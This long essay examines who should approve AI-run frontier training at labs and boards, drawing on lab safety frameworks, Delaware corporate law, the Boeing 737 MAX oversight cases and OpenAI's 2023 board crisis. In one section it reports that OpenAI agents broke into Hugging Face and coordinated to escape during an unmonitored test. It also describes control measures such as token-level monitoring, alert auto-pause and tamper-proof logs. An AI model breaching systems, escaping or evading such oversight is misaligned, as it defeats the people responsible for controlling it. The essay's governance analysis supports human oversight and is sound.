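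OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates advising from deciding more clearly. Staff test a model and compile a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report covers the ways severe harm could occur, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The SAG can ask for more testing, or it can recommend going ahead, strengthening the safeguards or changing the form of deployment.

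The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can accept the remaining risk against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). It can also decide without the SAG's participation, because the group has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

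The SAG still has some influence of its own. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and are the basis for the thresholds. It also decides whether the framework applies to a model when this is unclear. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations on capability levels and safeguards. A chief executive who rejected the group's advice would therefore find it hard to hide this from staff.

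OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the company's leadership or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. When OpenAI published the first version of the framework in 2023, William reported that the board could withhold a model's release even if leadership had judged the model safe. The 2025 version keeps the board's power to reverse decisions. However, leadership doesn't need the board's consent to begin a run, so the directors have to learn of a decision in time to reverse it, and general visibility into processes doesn't guarantee that they will hear about a particular run.

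The director's request is less certain to enter this chain at all. The framework is mostly about deployments, but it also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance in capability. It also covers changes in how the company uses an existing model, if they make the earlier reports out of date. Giving an agent the authority to launch its own training runs looks like such a change, so the SAG could reasonably claim the case.

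But the SAG would then be assessing whether the agent could cause severe harm, not whether a run may go ahead without human decisions. The framework lists human approval of an agent's actions only as one example of a possible safeguard. OpenAI must strengthen security when a model reaches the High level for self-improvement, and must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Between those levels, the framework does not specify who may let agents train a model alone.

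*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, proposed adding a category for raw capability and economic value. It warned that a sufficiently useful model would put people under pressure to let it make decisions without human oversight. OpenAI's 2025 categories cover what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but not the pressure on the company to stop supervising it.

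Two later OpenAI documents add detail but do not name a different approver. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance in Europe, where the Irish company's directors also oversee the risks. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but that sentence does not specify who approves it.

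OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's safeguards by stage. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse after release. This approach suits automated training better than one built around release, because agents would train their successors during the first two stages. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but someone still has to decide whether the agent may start a run inside it.

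Parts of the chain are also changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework on August 18, saying it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model at that level, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

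The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which prepares the evidence for these decisions, in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute matters because the SAG and the chief executive mostly judge what others have written for them. If those writers lose time or independence, the decision gets worse even though the formal approval chain is unchanged.

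### Decisions that never reach the chain

The breach that prompted the rewrite shows how much employees below the named approver decide. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, counts more than 17,000 actions in the attack over one weekend. It also lists the choices OpenAI's employees made: how to test a model of unknown ability, whether and how to supervise it, what to do on discovering that agents were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume.

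The group is arguing for a position, but its list is useful. Each choice on it affected safety at least as much as a formal decision to deploy would have. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The Capabilities Report is meant for judgements about capability like this one, which the company got wrong well before the model was near release.

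In late October 2025, OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that decisions on safety and security must come before financial considerations, as Fortune (2025) reported. Such a promise is hard to apply when the people deciding don't realise that safety and financial considerations are in conflict. For example, a team that skips monitoring because it thinks a model is weak probably regards this as good engineering.

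OpenAI has since turned at least one of these choices into a rule. It now requires new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, the cheaper counterpart to Astra. The monitoring checks every token (each small piece of text that a model reads or writes) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that it adds about 20% to the computing a run needs. The rule is an improvement because a team under pressure can no longer avoid that extra computing by deciding that its own model is harmless.

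### A veto over training runs

OpenAI's September guidelines come much closer to the director's request. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be mandatory before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make one for AI as rigorous as those industries' safety cases.

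*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure. The safety case covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Another employee then writes a dissent report, identifying holes in the argument and independently assessing the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to the head of safety, the chief scientist, and either the head of research or a vice president, any of whom can block the run alone.

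This is a large change from the SAG's position. A head of safety who thinks the director's plan is dangerous could refuse it, instead of advising against it and leaving the decision to the chief executive. The other two vetoes probably matter less, because research leaders and chief scientists usually want frontier runs to go ahead. But their vetoes make it harder to claim later that nobody senior had understood the plan.

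It is unclear how the veto fits with the rest of OpenAI's rules. The chief executive is not one of the three, yet under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive or a designee makes "all final decisions". If the chief executive can overrule the head of safety, the veto is only strong advice. If the chief executive cannot, the two documents conflict, and the rewrite should settle which one prevails. OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice and expects to revise them.

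They are also limited to reinforcement learning, so a company following them could let agents plan and carry out pretraining without a safety case. They apply to every frontier reinforcement learning run, but removing the last human decision doesn't trigger any extra step, so the director could submit a safety case for an unattended run in the same way as for any other. The reviewers could refuse it for being unattended, but they would have to think to ask whether it was.

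Some less prominent provisions would be especially useful for automated training. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that a company should be able to identify everything a misaligned model was later used for, such as generating data or scoring other models. In an automated loop, one model could affect the next in these ways. The senior leaders responsible for a run must also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

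The guidelines also call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time. This reverses the usual default, under which training continues until someone intervenes. But the pause would protect against very little if agents could acknowledge the alerts themselves, so for a fully automated run the guidelines would need to specify that a person must acknowledge them.

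### Google DeepMind and the others

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan, which a corporate governance body reviews and approves. The framework names three councils as examples of such a body. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses the risks of highly capable AI and recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles. The Trust & Safety Compliance Council belongs to Google itself. Because these are only examples, the framework doesn't specify which council would receive the director's request.

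Google DeepMind already reviewed safety cases before launching models externally. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to take place before large-scale internal deployment too, once a model reaches one of its levels for automated research. If the director's agents were capable enough and the deployment large enough, someone other than the director would have to find the safety case adequate before deployment. On paper, this is better timed than Anthropic's Risk Reports, which can come months after internal use begins.

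The remaining companies published frameworks in 2025 that contain less about training. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving a recommendation about deployment. Amazon has a threshold for AI that can fully automate the research and development of frontier models, but crossing it leads to a senior leadership review before deployment. At Meta, a leadership team approves the release of a model. Its February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so automated training would come up only if it raised one of those risks. xAI described assigning "risk owners" to particular dangers but did not name anyone who approves a training run.

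Outsiders, and employees trying to find out who approved a run, can learn almost nothing from phrases like Amazon's "senior leadership" or Meta's "a leadership team", though these may have precise meanings inside the companies. A rule for automated training should name the specific position that has authority to approve it.

The table sets out each company's approval chain. "Not specified" means that the document assigns the role to nobody in particular.

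| Company and document | Drafts | Advises | Approves | Can refuse | Can reverse | Is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP | In-house experts | Staff, and usually some outsiders | Chief executive and RSO | Either, if they must agree | Not specified | Board and trust, afterwards |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Staff | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | Board | SSC |
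| OpenAI, training guidelines | Training team | Author of the dissent report | Research head or vice president, safety head and chief scientist | Each of the three | Not specified | SSC |
| Google DeepMind | Staff | AGI Safety Council | A governance body, such as a council | The same body | Not specified | Governments, for some serious risks |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Specialist reviewers | A leadership team | The same team | Not specified | Not specified |
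| Microsoft | Staff | Staff recommending deployment | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | The same officers | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amazon | Staff | Not specified | Senior leadership | Senior leadership | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Where the "Can reverse" column is blank, the board may still be able to reverse the decision, because boards have general powers over management whether or not a safety framework mentions them. But a director relying on those powers must first persuade the rest of the board that the matter is its business. A written right to reverse makes that step unnecessary.

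### Separating the owner, the overseer and the auditor

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more to say about roles. It is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. The safety chapter asks companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for the most serious risks:

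- Ownership goes to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research.
- Support and monitoring goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be in charge of research or products.
- Oversight goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- Assurance goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who checks whether the system works and informs the overseers.

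The code treats these arrangements as sufficient, and a company may organise itself differently if it can justify doing so. Under the code, a company should also continue developing a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, but it can choose who makes that finding. The code alone therefore does not determine who would approve the director's run.

Banks and other heavily regulated businesses have long used a simpler version, with a risk owner, an overseer and an auditor. In the director's case, the head of research, who wanted the run, would own the risk and could not say afterwards that safety was another department's job. The overseer would question the plan and the owner's reasons for it. The auditor would check that staff did the tests they reported and that the person named as deciding actually made the decision, but wouldn't judge whether the run was wise.

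OpenAI's training guidelines match this pattern fairly well. The leaders in charge of a run are accountable for it, the head of safety can refuse it, the SSC has access to the safety case, and auditors must have enough access to verify the safety case's claims. The Preparedness Framework matches less well because its appointment rules don't stop the chief executive from filling the SAG with people who run research, so the people advising on a run could also be responsible for it.

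At Anthropic, the RSO approves development decisions, oversees how the company carries out the policy and interprets the policy in doubtful cases. An RSO who approved the director's run would later be responsible for checking that such approvals were working properly. Whether the post would satisfy the code's rule on monitoring also depends on what else the RSO manages. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the reviewers don't assess whether its decisions were good.

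A company with thousands of staff has little reason to combine the roles for its first unattended frontier run, since it can delay the run by a few days while a second person reads the plan. The reasons for combining them are stronger at small companies, which may have too few qualified people to fill every post. One officer who knows the models well can also act quickly, and when several bodies share responsibility, each may assume that another has read the difficult part.

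Automated training makes it harder for an auditor to verify that a person approved a launch, because the auditor has to rely on the company's records and agents may be writing them. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by requiring tamper-proof storage of agents' activity during reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use. A company should store its record of human approvals the same way, in a system that the agents can read but not write to.

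## What a board of directors can decide, and what it has to know

At Anthropic and OpenAI, directors normally hear about a safety decision after executives have made it. The companies chose this arrangement. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law lets a board keep almost any business decision for itself, including whether to approve a single training run. But directors might not know enough to use that power well. Boeing's directors did not know enough about the 737 MAX, and court records show why in unusual detail.

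### What a board can keep or hand over

Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts a company's business under the direction of its board. Directors delegate most decisions to executives, but they can take them back. A board could require its own vote before any fully automated training run starts. The directors could repeal that rule at their next meeting, so a board that wanted it to last would put it in the company's charter, which can't be changed without a shareholder vote.

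The board can also give the decision to a committee of its members. A committee can use nearly all of the board's powers, with exceptions such as changing the bylaws or approving matters on which shareholders must vote, so a committee of three directors could approve or refuse a training run. The board can let executives decide instead, but the directors still have to supervise them.

Courts rarely ask whether directors decided wisely. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted loyally, in good faith and on an informed basis, and it defers to them unless a plaintiff can show otherwise. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the plaintiffs showed that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, had not been adequately informed when they agreed to sell it. The directors had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting called a day earlier, after a 20-minute talk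 from the chief executive and without reading the merger agreement. Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, although the sale price was well above the stock's market price. Directors who approved an automated training run after a 20-minute talk from the head of research would be in much the same position.

They probably wouldn't have to pay damages, though. Delaware responded to that case by allowing corporate charters to protect directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and such clauses are now common. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and from experts chosen with reasonable care, which is sensible because no director can repeat the safety tests. But this protection covers a report from the head of research as well as one from an outside engineer, so directors have little legal reason to ask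 for the outside report.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose charters name a public purpose. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company can give up some profit to protect the public, but they generally have to connect that decision to the long-run interests of shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. They could refuse a profitable automated training run because it endangered outsiders, without arguing that the refusal would eventually benefit shareholders.

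They could also approve it. The statute doesn't rank these interests, and it protects a decision by informed, disinterested directors as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would have made it. A member of the public harmed by a model cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose. Shareholders can, but only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The form therefore does much more to help a board that wants to be cautious than to make other boards cautious.

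### The duty to keep watch

Directors can also be liable for failing to supervise. This duty of oversight is known as the Caremark duty, after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over allegations that included illegal payments to doctors. In 1996, the judge, William Allen, approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit and reasoned that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He also called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", which *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes in its account of the latest Boeing ruling.

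Shareholders can win by showing that directors made no effort to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored it. In both cases, shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) explains that this requires directors to have known they were not doing their duty, so even gross negligence is not enough.

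In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker. The company had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to pass such reports on. The court allowed the suit because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The safety of training seems at least as central to a company whose main product is AI models.

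A board also cannot let managers choose what it hears. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* reports that a court rejected a reporting system in which management decided whether and when to report on compliance. The court dismissed a separate claim that the directors had ignored warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration, because they apparently had not been fully informed of how important the warnings were. Directors' ignorance can therefore help them defend against a claim that they ignored warnings, while supporting a claim that they failed to set up adequate reporting.

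In 2023, a court extended the duty of oversight to officers in a suit by McDonald's shareholders, who had accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. The court held that officers must look out for serious problems in the areas they run and report them upwards. If Anthropic's RSO or OpenAI's head of safety were legally an officer and learned that agents were illegally launching unapproved runs, deliberately keeping quiet could breach their duty to the company, whatever its safety framework required.

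The duty leaves a large gap for automated training. Delaware courts distinguish the risk of breaking the law, which directors may not knowingly accept, from business risk, which is theirs to judge. No US law yet specifically prohibits a company from letting AI systems train a model without human decisions. A board that approved such a run after a proper discussion would therefore probably be safe from an oversight claim, even if the run ended badly. A company can narrow the gap by writing board approval into its safety framework, because California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Skipping the vote could then break the law, which directors must take more seriously than a breach of internal procedure.

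### What Boeing's directors knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could force a plane that was flying normally into a dive.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A diver later died while searching for victims. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

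The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and very weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the report found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, customers and pilots, and concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the plane's certification had complied with the regulations, so a board that asked only about compliance could have received a reassuring answer.

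Boeing's board was badly placed to ask about aircraft safety. Zurn (2021), in *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig*, described a board with no committee responsible for safety and no regular time for discussing it. The audit committee handled risk, but mainly financial risk. Engineering groups reviewed safety but reported to management and had no direct line to the directors. Managers sometimes mentioned safety to the board, but no rule specified what they had to report.

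After the first crash, the directors relied heavily on the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who maintained that the plane was safe. The table combines the court's account with dates from *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019), the testimony of a former senior manager at the factory that built both planes.

| Date | What happened | What the board did or received |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2018 | Pierson urges the head of the 737 programme to halt production | The warning goes to management |
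| October 29, 2018 | First crash | No immediate board meeting |
| November 23, 2018 | The directors hold a call about the crash | Attendance is optional |
| December 16–17, 2018 | Regular board meeting | First formal meeting since the crash |
| February 2019 | The directors consider an internal investigation | They postpone it |
| February 19, 2019 | Pierson writes to the board | The letter asks for urgent action |
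| March 10, 2019 | Second crash | Pierson has had no reply |
| April 2019 | The board sets up a committee to review aircraft policies and processes | Directors begin a dedicated safety review |

In September 2021, Zurn let shareholders proceed with their oversight claims that the directors had no real system for monitoring safety and had ignored the warning of the first crash. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' well-supported allegations are true, and the case settled before a trial could test them. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety, and separated the posts of chairman and chief executive. A permanent Aerospace Safety Committee now supervised the work, and a new internal safety organisation reported to it and to the chief engineer.

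Soon after the new system was in place, on January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel filling an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at the factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back. Nobody had recorded their removal or inspected the finished work either, so no report to the board could have mentioned the missing bolts.

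By then the directors were discussing safety at every board meeting, and the safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The directors also knew that employees sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. The audit committee learned from a 2023 report that the frequency of these errors had held steady since 2021, despite management's efforts to fix the problem.

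Shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. The ruling was based on three points: most of the warnings the shareholders cited were general, some had no connection to the door plug, and management was working on the problems it reported. The shareholders had described supposed red flags over 95 pages of their complaint, and Boeing argued that they had used the term too broadly for it to mean anything.

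Lawyers differ on how much the ruling changed. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* treats it as narrowing directors' liability, while Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) treats it as a restatement of settled law. Skadden also notes that other states have been trying to attract companies by calling Delaware too hard on directors, so directors could face a weaker duty if their company reincorporates elsewhere. On either reading, Boeing's directors could satisfy their legal duty while a serious manufacturing problem continued for years. An AI company therefore needs a higher standard for board approval than the law requires.

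### Whether a board should approve automated training

The best reason for involving the board is that most directors do not work for the chief executive. A head of safety who refuses to approve a training run may lose a promotion, colleagues' goodwill or a job. An outside director has less to lose and can question the chief executive as an equal. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that boards oversee how senior managers decide about risk. Directors are not entirely impartial, since many own shares and the chief executive usually sits on the board, but they are generally less involved in the launch than anyone in management.

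Board approval also comes with a legal duty and leaves a record. Shareholders of a Delaware company can demand certain records to investigate suspected wrongdoing, so it is important for boards to document how they oversee safety, as the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) pointed out after the first Boeing ruling. Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), who represented Boeing and its directors in the second case, stress in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* how valuable detailed records were to the defence. A record is also useful before any lawsuit, because weak reasons are easier to see if the head of research must explain in writing why a run no longer needs a person. But the prospect of a lawsuit can also lead boards to keep minutes that show diligence without recording much of the argument.

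The first argument against giving the board this power is that few directors have the expertise to judge whether an alignment test would catch a model that was hiding its aims. Even the specialists at METR and Anthropic could not be sure whether research had doubled in speed. A director who has only a weekend to study a slide deck will mostly have to trust the people who prepared it.

That person is likely to work for the executive who wants the run. Managers can mislead a board without lying, by choosing which tests to show or by putting the worst result deep in a long report. Asking for more reports may not help. Boeing's later directors received copious reports and still had to find the ones that mattered. For each run, the board should get a short account of which decisions people will no longer make, what the agents will be able to reach and change, how staff would notice a failure,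 and what the best-informed critic says. It should also be told what has changed since the last approval, because an agent that was safe with one set of permissions might not be safe with another.

A board that meets six times a year can carry out its ordinary duties but may be too slow for research that changes every week.

### When a month of progress takes three days

Suppose automated research achieves in three days what used to take a month. This hypothetical rate is ten times the old pace and far above Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration. A board that meets every 30 days would have to review what used to be ten months of progress at each meeting, compared with one month of progress if it could convene within 72 hours.

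Ten months of progress at the old pace could include several generations of experiments, each based on the one before. By the time the directors discovered a bad decision from the first week, agents might have used its results in everything that followed. If research moved at only twice the old pace, a monthly meeting would cover just two months of such progress. A meeting schedule that works now could therefore become inadequate as research speeds up, so the board should base its schedule on the amount of progress between meetings as well as the calendar.

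The harm is different if a run has to wait for approval. Agents cannot build on a run that has not started, so a slow board delays the whole project. At this rate, a 30-day delay would lose the company as much progress on that project as it used to make in ten months. Executives would soon ask for standing permission to go ahead without a vote. Boards that want to keep the power to approve runs therefore have to decide quickly enough that the company can accept the wait.

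The board can do much of its work before a request arrives. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers decide how much risk they will accept, and predict which safeguards they will need, before the final training run. The board could settle these questions at its ordinary meetings. When a request came in, its advisers could spend the first day checking new test results and the second hearing objections and management's reply. On the third day, the directors could question both sides and vote. Three days is probably too short for a company's first fully automated run, which would raise questions nobody had considered. Three days is more realistic for a later run that resembles one the board has already examined.

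### What the board needs before it votes

The board needs a technical adviser whom it hires, pays and can dismiss. The adviser should be able to read training logs, repeat selected tests and talk to researchers without a manager present. Boeing shows why access matters as much as expertise. An independent engineer might have asked why software that could force the nose down relied on a single sensor. But Boeing's management had withheld information even from the FAA, so an engineer who saw only the board's papers might never have learned enough to ask. The door plug's missing bolts would have been harder to catch, because the records did not show that they were missing. Someone would have had to watch the work or notice that an expected record did not exist. In automated training, an adviser should therefore sample what agents actually did, including steps the agents did not explain.

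Directors also need to hear directly from people who think the run is unsafe. In July 2018, Pierson repeated his recommendation to stop production at a meeting with the head of the 737 programme, who replied, "We can't do that. I can't do that." After the first crash, Pierson contacted the chief executive and then spoke to the company's lawyers, who reported that Boeing had found no sign of embedded safety problems. Pierson then wrote to the board, 19 days before the second crash.

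Pierson's letter to the board complicates the account in which employees' complaints stopped with management, though he had retired by then and was writing from outside the company's reporting system. Being able to write to the board is also not enough, since no procedure required the board to answer this letter before letting the planes keep flying. It is doubtful that an answer would have prevented the second crash. Pierson was worried about tired workers and production defects, while the House investigation concentrated on the plane's design and certification. KIRO 7 reported that Boeing called the suggested link between production problems and the crashes "completely unfounded". Still, Pierson asked for an independent team to examine the factory's data and interview its staff, and directors who had met him could have ordered that review and widened it.

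Before voting on an automated run, the board should hear from the strongest dissenter, without the dissenter's manager in the room, and record its answer to the objections. OpenAI's dissent reports and the internal comments that Anthropic sends to its board would be useful starting points. Asking to speak shouldn't be enough to stop a run, but the directors should have to give a reason for going ahead.

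For urgent decisions, the board needs a quorum small enough to assemble quickly but large enough for its approval to be meaningful. Under Delaware's default rule, a board of nine needs five directors present, and three votes can carry a decision. The bylaws can reduce the quorum to three, so that two votes are enough. Two directors should not be able to authorise the company's first unattended frontier run. A standing committee of five would be better, with named alternates and a minimum of three votes for approval, however many members attend. Directors can meet by phone or video, so distance need not delay them.

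Boeing's record suggests that a company can make directors respond quickly by giving a committee the job beforehand. In 2018 the directors took 25 days to hold an optional call about a crash that had killed 189 people. In 2024 the safety committee met within a day of the door plug accident, met twice more in the following week, and planned a factory inspection that took place on January 18. However, a request to remove one human approval may look routine and not get the attention that an accident in the news does. The company should therefore have to call the meeting for every such request, without first deciding whether it is important enough.

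If the committee cannot meet, approval should be withheld. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's default was to carry on, so the MAX kept flying while the directors postponed their investigation. The FAA estimated after that crash that there could be about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if the problem wasn't fixed. If Boeing's managers had needed the directors' consent to keep delivering the plane, they would have had a strong reason to bring the board the best evidence quickly.

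If the default is no until the board votes, anyone who can prevent a meeting can block approval, including directors who don't answer the phone. Alternate directors reduce that problem, and the chief executive should not control who gets called. The default would also do harm if it interrupted safety work or a service that customers depend on. But a new training run can wait until enough directors are available to vote, and the company can use the chips for work it has already approved in the meantime.

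## Who can overrule or replace the board

Directors can withhold approval only while they keep their seats. If somebody can replace them within a week, a chief executive who wants an automated training run can try to have them replaced instead of persuading them. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to set up a body that Google could not overrule. OpenAI's directors thought they already were such a body, but found in November 2023 that they had much less power than the legal documents suggested.

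### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. As a condition of the sale, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google agreed but never disclosed who sat on it. The founders then sought a stronger guarantee. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated for years over a separate legal structure, possibly one used by nonprofit groups. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. In April 2021, DeepMind's staff heard that Google had called off the talks and that a board mostly of senior Google executives would review the lab's work instead.

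By then Google had little reason to agree. DeepMind had been losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in 2019 its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. An independent DeepMind would have needed someone else to pay for its researchers and chips, and that backer would probably have wanted control too. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, took charge of the combined lab, so he kept his influence despite losing the negotiation, but only for as long as Google wants him to have it. The founders had their best chance of a binding veto before the sale, when Google still needed their signatures.

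### Five days at OpenAI

On paper, OpenAI already had roughly the structure DeepMind's founders wanted. A nonprofit's board controlled the business, could dismiss the chief executive, and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote on the board. OpenAI advised investors to view their money as something like a donation.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026). By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to follow them, according to Fortune (2026). Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed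 the letter too. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and many employees had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Plenty of staff also had sincere reasons to sign the letter, because they admired Altman or thought the directors had been reckless.

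The new board commissioned a law firm to review the affair. The review, which finished in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety. It found that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him and that they had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. Fortune describes the dismissal as "reportedly in part over safety concerns". The two accounts can be reconciled. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which would be both a reason to distrust him and a safety concern.

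Many people concluded that the board lost because it failed to explain itself. It accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no example, so employees had to weigh an unexplained accusation against a leader they knew. Toner said the directors kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything possible to stop them if he had known. That may well be true, but the secrecy left them without allies when the news came out. They might have kept control if they had prepared a written case, found a willing successor and spoken privately with a few people beforehand.

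The more pessimistic view is that no explanation would have been enough. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and was ready to employ its entire staff. The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but using it could have left them in legal control of a company with almost no employees.

We can't tell from the record which view is right, because OpenAI's board never properly tried to explain itself. The pessimistic view matters more for an approver of automated training, since a board can prepare a better explanation next time but cannot easily stop its staff from leaving. Refusing a training run is much less drastic than dismissing a popular chief executive, though, and few people would resign over a month's delay. The danger is that the chief executive goes ahead anyway. The directors' last resort would then be dismissal, and everyone involved would remember that OpenAI's chief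 executive was reinstated within days of being dismissed.

Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever left it with an independent board to protect its social mission, and could not easily remove the members. After Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories, several US states took almost $1 billion of pension money out of Unilever. Fried, a critic of the structure, called it "an ill-considered arrangement" in an interview with Fortune and had assumed that nobody would copy it. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee over the board's objections.

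An approver can be very hard to dismiss and still lose control of the activity. An AI company could bypass its approver by moving a training run to a subsidiary or a partner's data centre that the approval rule doesn't mention. The rule should therefore cover any run that uses the company's models, staff or chips, whichever legal entity launches it.

### What OpenAI's foundation controls

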